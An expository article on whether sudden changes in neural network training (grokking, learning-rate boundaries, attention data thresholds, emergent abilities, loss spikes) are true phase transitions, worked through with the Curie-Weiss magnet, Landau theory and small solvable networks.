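# Kinds of Discontinuity in Neural Network Learning: Training Time, Data, Hyperparameters, Scale and Loss Spikes

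## What a phase transition is, and where learning is said to have one

In physics, a phase transition is a point at which the behaviour of a large system changes non-smoothly as an outside quantity, such as temperature, passes a particular value. Examples are water boiling and a magnet losing its magnetism when it gets hot enough. Researchers who train neural networks use the same term, often alongside "emergence", for sudden changes that occur partway through training, or as the training settings, the amount of data or the size of the model is varied. Some of these changes closely resemble phase transitions in physics, while others share little with them beyond a steep curve on a plot.

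A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a short way in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and weight decay adds a pull on the weights toward zero. Settings like these, which a person picks before training, are called hyperparameters. A random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved partway through a run, from which training can resume.

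### Five sudden changes

Clock arithmetic means adding two numbers, dividing by a fixed number, and keeping the remainder. A small network trained on some of the possible sums can fit all of them early on and still fail on the sums it hasn't seen. It may need much more training before its loss on the unseen sums drops. Researchers call this grokking. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) points out that useful internal structure can build up throughout this delay while accuracy, a coarse measure, stays flat.

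Other jumps appear on a map of training settings, with no time axis. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026) draws such a map for a linear network that learns from a "teacher" network, after a single update. Its axes are the learning rate and the inverse of the spread of the initial random weights. Below the lower of two boundary learning rates, the network is in a disordered phase. Between the two boundaries, one eigenvalue separates from the random bulk and lines up with the signal the network is supposed to learn.

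A transition can also occur as the amount of training data increases. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained networks with a single layer of attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each position in a text draws on the others. The networks learned to output, at every position, the token just before it, and the number of training sequences varied between runs. With the usual "softmax" form of attention, the loss dropped abruptly at around 300 sequences. Networks trained on fewer sequences spread their attention evenly over the whole text, while those trained on more attended to the preceding token.

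A fourth kind of discontinuity appears as models get larger. On some benchmarks, small models score near chance and models above a certain size succeed, which is what people usually mean by an emergent ability. Zhao warns that a smoothly improving skill can also produce this pattern if the benchmark gives credit only above a threshold.

The last kind of discontinuity is a loss spike, a sudden rise in the training loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, reports one in its largest model, whose training loss was logged at every step. At step 84,114 of the first training phase, the loss began to climb from about 0.9. It reached 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The run then resumed from the checkpoint at step 82,001, and the spike did not recur on the second pass over the same steps.

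A reader can't tell from the term "phase transition" alone which of these a writer means. In *K2-Horizon*, the heading "The Phase Transition" refers to the step at which the engineers switched to a different mixture of training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, applies the term broadly to qualitative shifts across model scale and across training, and states that it does not assume the shifts are discontinuous. Both uses are harmless in context, but they can mislead a reader who expects what the term implies in physics, such as a sharp boundary, universal behaviour near it, and perhaps warning signs on the approach. "Abrupt change" is a safer name for a steep curve until someone has shown that it is more than steep.

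### A magnet in one equation

The simplest model of a magnet with a phase transition goes back to Pierre Curie in 1895 and Pierre Weiss in 1907. It has N spins, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Every spin interacts equally strongly with every other spin, and a pair has lower energy when both point the same way. As *Curie-Weiss magnet* (2013) explains, the model divides the strength of each interaction by N, which keeps the total energy proportional to N. The magnetization, m, is the average of all the spins. It is 0 when half the spins point each way and 1 when they all point up.

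Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, builds the equation for m in two steps. First take one spin alone in a magnetic field of strength h, measured in units of temperature. Its probabilities of pointing up and down are in the ratio e^h to e^−h, so its average value is tanh h, a smooth S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Now put the spin among the others with no outside field. Weiss's approximation replaces the fluctuating pull of the other spins by their average, so that each spin feels a field proportional to m itself. Write that field as m·Tc/T, where T is the temperature and Tc is a constant set by the strength of the interactions. Since every spin is alike, the average spin has to equal the m that produced the field:

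m = tanh(m·Tc/T)

This is the mean-field equation, and one can solve it by guessing m, computing the right-hand side, and repeatedly feeding the result back in. At T = 1.1Tc, starting from m = 1 gives 0.72, 0.58, 0.48, 0.41, and the values keep shrinking toward zero. At T = 0.9Tc, the same procedure gives 0.80, 0.71, 0.66 and settles at m ≈ 0.525, which is more than half the maximum magnetization, with no outside field.

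The difference arises because tanh x is smaller than x for all positive x. At or above Tc, the factor Tc/T is at most 1, so the right-hand side is smaller than the left for any positive m, and the only solution is m = 0. Below Tc, the factor exceeds 1, and the right-hand side is larger when m is small. A nonzero solution then exists, along with its mirror image at −0.525. The positive solution is about 0.17 at 0.99Tc and about 0.96 at half of Tc.

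Temperature is the control parameter because it is set from outside the magnet, and varying it moves the magnet from one phase to the other. Magnetization is the order parameter, which is zero in one phase and clearly nonzero in the other. A neural network can also have a control parameter and an order parameter. In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022), for instance, weight decay is the control parameter.

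### Free energy, and what "non-analytic" means

At T = 0.9Tc the value m = 0 still solves the equation. To see why the magnet does not stay there one needs the free energy, which weighs the energy of a state against the number of ways of realizing it. Formally, take every possible arrangement of the spins, add up exp(−energy/T) over all of them, and call the sum Z. The free energy is −T ln Z. Grouping the arrangements by their magnetization gives a free energy for each value of m. Per spin, and in units of T, it is

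φ(m) = −(Tc/2T)·m² − s(m)

where s(m) is the logarithm of the number of arrangements with magnetization m, divided by N. The first term rewards alignment. The second rewards disorder, because far more arrangements have m near 0 than near 1. Setting the slope of φ to zero gives back the tanh equation, so the solutions found above are the flat points of this curve.

At 0.9Tc, φ is −0.693 at m = 0 and −0.701 at m = 0.525, a difference of about 0.008 per spin. The probability of finding the magnet at magnetization m is roughly proportional to exp(−N·φ(m)), so the ratio of the two probabilities grows exponentially with N, the number of spins. With 100 spins, a magnetization of 0.525 is two or three times as likely as zero. With 10,000 spins, it is about 10³⁵ times as likely. Most of what follows about finite systems depends on this effect of size.

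A phase transition is a point where a system's behaviour is non-analytic in a control parameter. A function is analytic at a point if a convergent power series reproduces it on both sides of that point. The magnetization of the infinite magnet is not analytic at Tc. It is exactly zero above Tc, and just below Tc it grows roughly as the square root of 3(1 − T/Tc). A power series that is zero all along one side of a point must also be zero on the other side, so no series can match the magnetization on both sides of Tc.

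The definition doesn't require a visible jump. The magnetization grows continuously from zero as the temperature falls below Tc, so this is a continuous transition, whereas at a first-order transition the order parameter jumps. In units of T, the minimum free energy per spin is −ln 2 everywhere above Tc, and just below Tc it is lower by about ¾(Tc/T − 1)². Its value and slope are continuous at Tc. Only its second derivative jumps, which is not visible on a plot of the free energy. The lone spins discussed below show the opposite case, a smooth curve that looks like a sudden jump.

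Learning has an example that closely resembles the magnet. *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) examines how a network's curvature at the end of training depends on the learning rate. In a limit of very wide networks, the final curvature is the same for every learning rate below a critical value and varies with the learning rate above it. By the argument just given, the curve is therefore non-analytic at the critical value. The paper notes that at finite width the curve may well be analytic even there.

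### What finite size does

That caveat applies to any system made of finitely many parts. Kadanoff shows why with a finite magnet. Its Z is a sum of finitely many exponentials, each a smooth, positive function of temperature. The sum is therefore smooth and positive, which makes its logarithm smooth too, so neither can have a singularity. *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) calls this old result the "extended singularity theorem".

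With only two spins, the average of m² is exactly 1/(1 + e^(−Tc/T)). It falls smoothly from 1 near absolute zero toward ½ at very high temperatures, passing through 0.73 at Tc without a jump or kink.

Physicists took some time to accept that a transition is sharp because the system is treated as infinitely large. At a 1937 meeting in memory of van der Waals, the audience could not agree on whether Z could account for a sharp transition at all, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote. The tanh equation can mislead here because it does not contain N, so taken literally it gives a transition even for a handful of spins. Kadanoff calls this a grave failure of the method. For the magnet with equal interactions, the equation is right only in the thermodynamic limit, where N goes to infinity. In that limit, the transition is exactly at Tc when the outside field is zero, as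 *When does propagation of chaos in the critical Curie-Weiss model stop?* (2026) sets out.

In a finite magnet, the average magnetization is zero at every temperature because "mostly up" and "mostly down" are equally likely, so we follow the typical size of m, ignoring its sign. This size varies smoothly with temperature. It is small at high temperature and large at low temperature, with a bend near Tc that gets sharper as N grows. *A surrogate by exchangeability approach to the Curie-Weiss model* (2023) gives the scaling law for the bend. Inside a band around Tc whose relative width is of order 1/√N, the typical size of m is of order 1/N^¼ and passes gradually from its high-temperature to its low-temperature behaviour.

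| Number of spins | Width of the window, as a fraction of Tc | Typical size of m at Tc |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.1 | about 0.3 |
| 10,000 | about 0.01 | about 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.001 | about 0.03 |

These widths are orders of magnitude, since where exactly a smooth bend begins is a matter of taste. With 100 spins, a temperature of 0.9Tc is at the edge of the window, which is why the odds computed above were only two or three to one. With 10,000 spins the same temperature is ten window-widths away and the matter is settled. A magnet of 10²⁰ spins would have a window of about one ten-billionth of Tc, and no laboratory could tell its curve from the singular one. (Real materials have different exponents, because their atoms interact mainly with neighbours.)

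Mainwood proposes that a finite system, such as a real magnet, has a phase transition whenever its infinite counterpart does. *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) discusses this proposal. An awkward consequence is that four spins arranged in a square would undergo a phase transition at the critical temperature that the physicist Lars Onsager calculated for an infinite sheet. The proposal therefore needs some requirement that the system be big enough for the infinite theory to describe it well. According to the same paper, working physicists mostly want to know whether a transition occurs, and leave open whether they mean a very large system or an infinite one. This is reasonable for 10²⁰ atoms but much less safe for a small network trained on a few hundred sequences, because the transition window may be wide enough to matter and nobody may have checked how it changes with size.

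### Steep curves that never become singular

A crossover is a rapid change that stays smooth even in the infinite limit. The simplest example is a set of N spins that do not interact. As the external field h goes from negative to positive, their magnetization follows tanh h, rising from −0.76 at h = −1 to 0.76 at h = 1. Increasing N reduces the scatter around this curve but does not change its shape, even in the limit of infinite N.

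Crossovers can be far steeper than that. If the interactions are restored and h is varied again at 1.1Tc, slightly above the transition temperature, the magnetization rises through zero 11 times as steeply as it does for the lone spin. At 1.01Tc, it rises 101 times as steeply. On a plot with a coarse axis, either curve would look like a jump, but both slopes stay finite however large the magnet becomes. Below Tc, the slope at h = 0 grows without limit as spins are added, and in the infinite magnet m jumps from a negative value to a positive one. These cases can be told apart only by comparing curves from systems of different sizes.

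A system can behave very differently before and after a change without having gone through a phase transition. Kadanoff infers that there is a transition between ice and liquid water because people can walk on one but not the other. His conclusion is correct, but the inference does not work in general, as his own phase diagram of water shows. Liquid water and vapour differ greatly at ordinary pressure, yet a suitable route through high temperature and pressure leads from one to the other without a transition.

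Lavie and colleagues found both cases in one copying task, which they studied with softmax attention and with a simplified "linear" attention. According to their theory, the linear version has a true continuous transition at a small number of training sequences, where the network starts to spread its attention evenly over the text. The copying pattern then takes over gradually from a little over 300 sequences, which is a crossover. For softmax attention, the theory predicts a first-order transition at about 300. The two networks end up doing the same thing at similar amounts of data, but through different kinds of change. Theory and experiment agree closely here, but the classification comes from the theory, because only the theory has an infinite limit.

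### Four questions to ask of any claim

The first is which quantity the experimenter varied. Weight decay, the learning rate and the number of training examples are natural counterparts of temperature, since the experimenter sets them from outside. Training time is different because the network keeps changing while training time increases, instead of settling at each value. Model size fits the analogy poorly for another reason. In the magnet, size N controls how sharp the change is and temperature T controls where it happens, but a plot of ability against model size puts size on the horizontal axis, where temperature would go.

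The choice of what to measure also matters. Zhao argues that the definition of an ability must include the family of models, the distribution of questions and the scoring rule, so a claim that omits any of them is incomplete. A good order parameter tracks what differs between the phases, as the strength of the copying pattern does in the attention example, but a benchmark score may not.

Third, which limit makes the change sharp? It could be infinite width, growing sequence length, or infinitely many samples, and a change might sharpen in one limit but not another. Zhao regards phase-transition language as only qualitative unless the writer specifies both a limit and an order parameter. That is a fair standard, and much of the literature on training curves does not meet it.

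The fourth question, which is easier to overlook, is whether the points on the curve belong to one run or to separate runs. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, use different names for the two cases. A training curve follows one network as it trains, while a learning curve shows performance against training set size, with a new run for each size, ideally averaged over many training sets. They note that many people call both "learning curves", which invites confusion.

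The distinction matters because each state of the network on a training curve develops from the one before. A late drop may therefore reflect only a delay, the time the network took to get from one kind of solution to another, with no boundary in any outside setting. Separate runs share no history, but comparing them can also hide a delay. Suppose more data shortens the wait before a network generalizes, and the experimenter stops every run after the same number of steps. Runs with little data will stop before the drop and runs with more data after it, so the plot will show a threshold in data that would move if every run had trained for longer. The *K2-Horizon* spike is a mixed case because the original pass and the replay shared a history up to step 82,001 and then diverged.

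Put to the five kinds of jump, the questions give quite different answers.

| Kind of jump | What is varied | What is measured | Limit on offer | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late drop in loss (grokking) | Training step | Loss on unseen examples | None in the experiment itself | One run |
| Learning-rate boundary | Learning rate | Curvature at the end of training | Infinite width | A separate run for each learning rate |
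| Data threshold in attention | Number of training sequences | Strength of the copying pattern; loss | A large scale factor in the theory, which grows with sequence length | Separate runs for each amount of data |
| Ability seen only in large models | Model size | Benchmark score | Usually none named | Separate models |
| Loss spike | Training step | Training loss | None | One run, sometimes with a replay from a checkpoint |

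## First-order and continuous transitions, and how to tell them apart

The magnet's transition is continuous, but water boiling in an open pan goes through a first-order transition, in which its density drops abruptly from that of liquid to that of steam. In 1937 Lev Landau described both kinds of transition with a single theory. Researchers mostly rely on this theory when they classify a neural network's transition as first-order or continuous, and it suggests experimental tests.

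### One valley that moves, or two that swap depth

Landau wrote the free energy near a transition as a short polynomial in the order parameter. For the magnet, expanding φ(m) at small m gives

φ(m) = constant + (r/2)·m² + m⁴/12, with r = 1 − Tc/T

Above Tc, r is positive and the curve has a single minimum at m = 0. The curve flattens around this minimum as r falls to zero. When r is negative, m = 0 is a local maximum, with a minimum on either side at m = ±√(−3r). At 0.99Tc that gives ±0.17, the value found earlier from the tanh equation. The polynomial has only even powers because flipping every spin leaves the energy unchanged.

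A first-order transition needs a curve with separate valleys. Take

φ(m) = (r/2)·m² − m⁴ + ½m⁶

and lower r slowly from 2. At first the only valley is at m = 0. At r = 4/3 a new pair of valleys appears at m = ±0.82, higher up than the central one. They sink as r falls, and at r = 1 they sit at ±1 and are exactly as deep as the centre. Below r = 1 they are deeper, so the lowest point of the curve has jumped from 0 to ±1. The central valley survives until r reaches zero. The polynomial itself changes smoothly throughout, and the jump comes entirely from a change in which valley is lowest.

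### What each order looks like in a set of runs

At r = 1 the system can be in either kind of valley, which physicists call coexistence. The hump between the valleys is 2/27 (about 0.074) high. Since the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−N·φ), the top of the hump is about 1,600 times less likely than the bottom of a valley when N is 100, and about 10³² times less likely when N is 1,000. Repeated measurements near the transition therefore fall into two clusters with almost nothing between them.

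The hump also keeps a large system that starts in the central valley there long after the outer valleys have become deeper, for a time that grows exponentially with N. Such a state is metastable, like liquid water below 0 °C. As r decreases, the system can stay at zero almost until r = 0, and as r increases again, it can stay away from zero almost until r = 4/3. This dependence on the direction in which r changes is called hysteresis.

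In a continuous transition, the valley becomes very flat and there is no hump to cross. The spread of m around zero is about 1/√(N·r), so it grows as r approaches zero until the m⁴ term limits it. In an infinite system, the fluctuations (N times the variance of m) diverge. The restoring pull is also proportional to r, so recovery time after a disturbance grows as 1/r, which physicists call critical slowing down.

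Each of these signatures suggests something to do with a set of training runs:

| Test | First-order | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Train many seeds at one setting near the boundary | Two clusters of final networks | One cluster, which widens toward the boundary |
| Raise the setting in small steps, continuing from the trained network, then lower it again | The jumps up and down come at different settings | The curve retraces itself if the steps are slow enough |
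| Record how long each run takes to settle | Very long for runs that must leave the wrong valley | Longest at the boundary, for every run |
| Plot the order parameter against the setting | A jump that sharpens with system size | A rise from zero without a jump |

Each of these tests can mislead when used alone. Below Tc, the magnet also has two clusters, one mostly up and one mostly down, although its transition with temperature is continuous. Symmetry produces these clusters, and many networks have similar symmetries, so the remedy is again to ignore the sign. Two clusters can also mean that some runs got stuck for reasons unrelated to a nearby transition. The same doubt applies to two-peaked results across seeds in studies of abilities that appear only in larger models. A fast sweep produces a hysteresis loop near a continuous transition too, because the network lags behind the setting.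 Slowing the sweep closes that loop but barely shrinks a first-order loop in a large system.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

A simple example is a chain of layers with one unit each, where every layer multiplies its input by one weight. The input and target output are both 1. The loss is half the squared error plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where λ is the weight decay. For any given product of weights, the sum of squares is smallest when the weights are equal in size, so we can find the best solution by setting them all to the same value w.

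With two layers the loss is

½(1 − w²)² + λw² = ½ + (λ − 1)w² + ½w⁴

This is the magnet's polynomial, with λ − 1 in place of the temperature term. For λ below 1 the minimum is at w² = 1 − λ, and for λ of 1 or more it is at zero. The network's output, which equals w², falls steadily to zero as λ rises, so the transition is continuous. The network also shows critical slowing down. For λ just above 1, gradient descent shrinks small equal weights toward zero over a time of about 1/(λ − 1), where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. This time is 10 at λ = 1.1 and 100 at λ = 1.01.

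With three layers the loss becomes

½(1 − w³)² + 1.5λw² = ½ + 1.5λw² − w³ + ½w⁶

The loss has zero slope at w = 0 and wherever λ = w − w⁴. The maximum of w − w⁴ is about 0.472, at w³ = ¼, so no non-zero solution exists when the weight decay λ is above that value. The non-zero minimum has the same loss as w = 0 when w³ = ½, at λ ≈ 0.397. As λ increases past this point, the output with the lowest loss jumps from 0.5 to 0.

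| λ | Two layers: best output | Three layers: output at the non-zero minimum | Three layers: loss there (0.5 at w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.145 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.399 |
| 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.493 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.503 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.546 |
| 0.48 | 0.52 | none | none |

Depth makes the difference because, at small weights, the benefit of fitting the target grows as w² with two layers and as w³ with three, while the penalty is proportional to w² in both cases. With two layers, which one is larger depends on their coefficients, so the minimum can move away from zero continuously. With three layers, the penalty is larger than the benefit close to zero for any positive λ, so a useful solution can only appear some distance away. By the same algebra, the output of a network with D layers jumps from (D − 2)/(D − 1) to 0. The size of the jump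 is zero for two layers, a half for three and two-thirds for four.

The three-layer chain also shows an extreme form of hysteresis. If training starts from a good solution and λ rises slowly, the network keeps working until λ reaches about 0.472, well past 0.397, where zero becomes the better solution. Lowering λ afterwards doesn't bring the good solution back, because w = 0 remains a local minimum for every positive λ. The result also depends on the starting weights. At λ = 0.3 the useful solution has clearly lower loss, but plain gradient descent reaches it only if the equal starting weights are above about 0.31. Smaller weights shrink to zero. An experimenter who always started with small weights would therefore put the boundary far below 0.397.

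*Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* proves a general result with the same pattern. Competition between prediction error and model complexity in the training loss produces a second-order (continuous) transition in networks with one hidden layer and a first-order transition in networks with more than one. The two-layer chain has one hidden layer, so its transition is continuous, while the three-layer chain has two, so its transition is first-order. The paper also connects the transition to posterior collapse, a failure in which a generative model's internal code stops carrying information about its input.

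The rule linking depth and order is specific to that setting, and older calculations in statistical physics found first-order transitions in shallower networks. *Weight decay induced phase transitions in multilayer neural networks* begins with a single-unit network and tracks how it changes with a scaled measure of the training set size. When that measure reaches 12, a second state appears, with small weights and low error on new examples. This state is metastable until the measure reaches about 15, where it becomes the most favourable. Once a scaled weight decay reaches 0.006, the transition disappears, much as the boundary between liquid water and vapour ends at high temperature and pressure. *The Cavity Approach to Noisy Learning in Nonlinear Perceptrons* reports a similar end point for a one-layer network. Below a critical training set size, the error on new examples varies continuously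 with weight decay, and a discontinuous transition first appears at that size. A smooth curve at one setting therefore doesn't rule out a first-order jump at a nearby one.

### Copying a token with two kinds of attention

The attention experiments of Lavie and colleagues are a good test of the Landau picture because the task stays the same while the order of the transition changes. Each training example is a sequence of 25 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of five. At each position the network must output the previous token, except at the first position, where it must output the last token in the sequence. This copying step is the first half of an induction head, a two-layer mechanism that lets language models continue a pattern seen earlier in the text.

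The theory is Bayesian and describes the result of training as a probability distribution over networks, called the posterior, which favours networks that fit the data and have small weights. An attention pattern here is a 25-by-25 table showing how much each position draws on every other position. Because of the task's symmetry, Lavie and colleagues can reduce this table to two order parameters, the strength of uniform attention to the whole text and the strength of attention to the previous token. The probability of a pair of values is proportional to exp(−χL·S), where S is a Landau-type curve, L is the sequence length and χ is a scale factor that weakens the noise. The product χL plays the role of the number of spins. In the experiments L was 25 and χ was 30, so χL was 750.

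With linear attention, S doesn't change when both order parameters change sign together. With few training sequences, S has a single valley at zero, and the network ignores its context. At about 23 sequences, the curvature in the uniform-attention direction changes sign, and that order parameter grows continuously from zero, as in the magnet. The curvature in the copying direction changes sign at about 322 sequences, but no second transition follows. Lavie and colleagues explain this with a toy model of two weakly coupled quantities. Each could have its own transition if they were uncoupled, but the coupling pulls the second away from zero as soon as the first turns on. The second then grows quickly but smoothly around its own threshold, so the change is a crossover. In the experiments, uniform attention weakened and copying strengthened beyond about 400 sequences.

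Softmax attention forces the weights in each row to add up to 1, so only one of the two order parameters is free, and attention is uniform by default before the network has learned anything. The curve for the free parameter has two valleys, one with weak copying and one with strong copying, which become equally deep at about 300 sequences. The softmax function may explain why two valleys form. Raising the score of the previous token by 1 above the others increases its share of attention only from 4% to about 10%, while raising it by 5 gives about 86%. The penalty grows as the square of the score, so a small step toward copying adds to the penalty but brings little benefit, much like a small weight in the three-layer chain.

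The theory also predicts how the thresholds grow with sequence length L and vocabulary size V. The continuous transition in linear attention scales roughly as V², the crossover as L^1.5·V^0.5, and the softmax jump as L·ln²L. Lavie and colleagues varied L and V one at a time, and the boundaries in the measured loss followed the predicted curves.

For the main comparison they trained ten networks at each of 14 training set sizes between 1 and 800. They used Adam, a standard optimizer, and then stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to training and samples from the posterior if run for long enough. Both methods gave order parameters close to the theory for both kinds of attention. The paper gives inconsistent values for the linear onset, 23 sequences in the theory and about 100 in the discussion of the experiments. In a separate check in the appendix, the attention pattern becomes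 nonzero at around 20, which favours the lower value.

The checks are better evidence for where the transition occurs than for its order. Every Langevin run started from the endpoint of an Adam run. The long-run distribution doesn't depend on the start, but near a first-order transition a run can take extremely long to leave the valley it began in, so the two methods' agreement near 300 sequences isn't fully independent confirmation. The softmax runs with Adam all reached the global minimum, so they showed no sign of metastability, even though their transition is supposed to be first-order. The linear runs, whose transition is continuous, split into two clusters of test loss, and Lavie and colleagues kept only the lower cluster for their main results. They filtered by loss alone, without looking at the order parameters, which is a reasonable safeguard. The linear networks also fluctuated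 strongly between about 300 and 600 sequences, where the theory predicts only a crossover. Someone who saw only the clusters and fluctuations could have assigned the wrong order to both networks. Continuing to train the softmax networks while adding sequences to the training set and then removing them would have tested the first-order claim more directly.

### Grokking as a first-order transition

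*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) applies the same reasoning to grokking in two small models. In the first, a network with one hidden layer learns from a "teacher" whose output depends on a single direction in the input, through a linear part and a smaller cubic part. In the second, a network learns clock arithmetic. The control parameter combines the amount of data, the noise, the network's width and the scale of its output weights into one number. The order parameter is defined for each neuron, and in the teacher model it measures how far that neuron's weights point along the teacher's direction.

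When the control parameter is small, the curve for one neuron has its lowest valley at zero, and all the neurons fluctuate around it. At a critical value, about 30.2 in the teacher model, valleys near +1 and −1 become as deep as the one at zero. Some neurons then align with the teacher, which reduces the network's error. Because that error favours alignment, reducing it weakens the tendency of other neurons to align. This feedback keeps the valleys equally deep over a range of the control parameter, and the share of aligned neurons grows across that range instead of jumping.

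Rubin and colleagues compare this to steam under compression. As droplets form, they relieve the pressure that favours condensation, so liquid and vapour coexist until all the vapour is gone. The average density changes gradually, although any small region is either liquid or vapour. The network's output behaves like the average density. In the clock-arithmetic model, the mixed phase runs from a noise level of about 0.227 down to about 0.175, and the error shrinks by roughly 30% across it, with a kink at each end but no jump. A histogram of neurons shows that the transition is first-order, though it would probably look continuous in a plot of the error alone.

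To test the teacher model, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, starting from 700 hidden neurons, 150 input dimensions and 3,000 examples. As they increased these numbers together, the onset of cubic learning became sharper, at a noise level of about 0.18, and the histograms of neurons moved closer to the theory. They estimate that the corresponding infinitely wide network, which can't adapt its features, would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part.

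The result supports a first-order transition in what neurons represent, at equilibrium. How much it says about grokking depends on several assumptions:

- The networks train with noise until they reach equilibrium, so training time, the usual axis of a grokking plot, plays no part in the theory. Rubin and colleagues describe grokking as an equilibrium phenomenon, driven by sample size, noise or width.
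- The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks with very small output weights.
- An approximation replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs. This removes the gap between performance on seen and unseen examples, as the paper acknowledges, and that gap is what defines grokking in the first place. An appendix reports that finite networks show both the gap and the same change in features.
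- The clock-arithmetic model trains on every possible sum, so it has no unseen sums. The evidence for it comes from solving the theory's equations numerically, along with agreement with earlier experiments.

*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) tests for a transition by comparing networks of different sizes. It treats the order of any transition as a separate question, because delayed generalization doesn't by itself imply a particular order.

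The order of a transition affects whether there is advance warning of a new ability. Lavie and colleagues argue that a first-order transition gives no warning because the system stays in its old valley right up to the boundary, whereas fluctuations grow before a continuous one. Rubin and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest watching for outliers among a network's neurons. In their theory, the aligned state is exponentially rare before the transition but becomes steadily less rare as the boundary approaches, and a layer with thousands of neurons gives thousands of chances to find a neuron in that state. A single softmax attention head has only one pattern to inspect, so the same kind of warning would require training many networks, with enough noise for them to leave the old valley occasionally.

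## Whether a finite network can have a true phase transition

Every real network has finitely many weights and trains for finitely many steps. A finite magnet cannot have a phase transition, because its partition function Z is a finite sum of smooth terms. A similar argument rules out phase transitions in networks in most cases, and the exceptions show where a sharp boundary can come from.

### Why a finite run is smooth

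A step of gradient descent replaces the weights w by w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate and ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss. If the network uses only additions, multiplications and smooth functions such as tanh, the loss is analytic in the weights, so each step's new weights are an analytic function of the old weights and η. A chain of analytic functions is analytic, so after any fixed number of steps the final weights are analytic in the learning rate, the weight decay and the starting weights. If we treat training as continuous downhill motion, the weights are also analytic in time, so the late drop of a grokking run has no non-analytic point, however steep it looks.

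The linear teacher-student model in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* is an explicit example of this. With unlimited data, each update multiplies the gap between the student's weights and the teacher's by 1 − η, so after t steps the gap is (1 − η)^t times its starting value, which is a polynomial in η. The table gives its absolute value.

| Learning rate | Gap after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
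|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | about 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 1.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 2.01 | 1.10 | 2.7 | about 21,000 |
| 2.1 | 2.6 | about 14,000 | about 10⁴¹ |

Each column comes from a smooth curve. The region around 2 where the outcome is still undecided is about 1/t wide, and it shrinks to a point only when t is infinite. Training time plays the same role here as the number of spins in the magnet.

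The Bayesian version of the argument is even more general. The posterior probability of a network is proportional to its prior probability, which favours small weights, times exp(−βE), where E is the training error and β sets how much the data count. Integrating this product over all possible weights gives Z. Since E is never negative, Z is analytic for every positive β, even if E has kinks. Z is also positive, so its logarithm is analytic, and so is the posterior average of any bounded quantity.

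A smooth change can still be steep, as the last column of the table shows. The argument applies to the weights and the loss, but not to accuracy on a finite test set, which changes in small steps of one question each. It also doesn't cover changes in the number of training examples, which is a whole number, so there is no derivative with respect to it. Theorists get around this by letting the number of examples grow together with another quantity, so that the ratio of the two becomes a continuous setting.

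### Where the argument fails

Many networks use the ReLU activation, which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps at zero. Suppose a ReLU unit has one weight, an input of 1 and a target of 1. If the weight starts at 0.001, one gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.5 moves it to about 0.5. If it starts at −0.001, the unit outputs zero, the slope of the loss is zero, and the weight never moves. So even in a finite network, the weight after one step can be a discontinuous function of the starting weight.

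If-then rules in a training recipe can also cause jumps. In *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026) halved the learning rate whenever the loss on held-out data stagnated for 10 passes, and stopped training after 20 passes without improvement. Under such rules, a tiny change in a setting can make a run stop at a different pass. These jumps have little in common with boiling, because each depends on one unit or one decision, and averaging over random starting weights usually smooths them out.

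Infinite training time provides a more robust exception. In the three-layer chain with a weight decay of 0.3, equal starting weights above about 0.31 lead to the useful solution, and smaller ones shrink to zero. At any finite time, the weight reached is a smooth function of the starting weight. But the range of starting weights that are still between the two outcomes narrows tenfold for roughly every 8 units of training time (steps multiplied by learning rate). In the limit, the function becomes truly discontinuous, even though the network has only three weights.

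Noise removes this boundary. A noisy run can move between solutions, and with the right kind of noise its long-run distribution is the smooth posterior, regardless of where the run started. A large network may need a time exponential in its size to make such a move, so the boundary remains if size goes to infinity before time, but not if time goes first.

The closest parallel to physics is the global minimum of the loss. In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda treat the lowest achievable loss, as a function of a hyperparameter, as the free energy, and call a transition nth-order if the nth derivative is the first to jump. For the two-layer chain, the lowest loss is ½ − ½(1 − λ)² when the weight decay λ is below 1, and ½ when it is above. The value and slope are continuous at λ = 1, but the second derivative jumps from −1 to 0. By this definition, a network with two weights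 has a second-order transition.

This is consistent with the smoothness argument, because the lowest of several smooth curves can have a corner where two of them cross. For example, a single spin in a magnetic field h points along the field at absolute zero, so its energy is −|h|, which has a corner at h = 0. At any temperature T above zero, its free energy is −T ln(2 cosh(h/T)), which is smooth. Scardecchia (2025) explains in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* that lowering the temperature to zero concentrates the probability on the global minima of the energy. Ziyin and Ueda get their free energy from this limit.

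The three-layer chain gives a sense of how low the temperature must be. At λ = 0.39, the useful solution has a loss about 0.0065 lower than the zero solution. Considering only this difference in loss, the useful solution is favoured by about two to one at a temperature of 0.01 and nearly 700 to one at 0.001.

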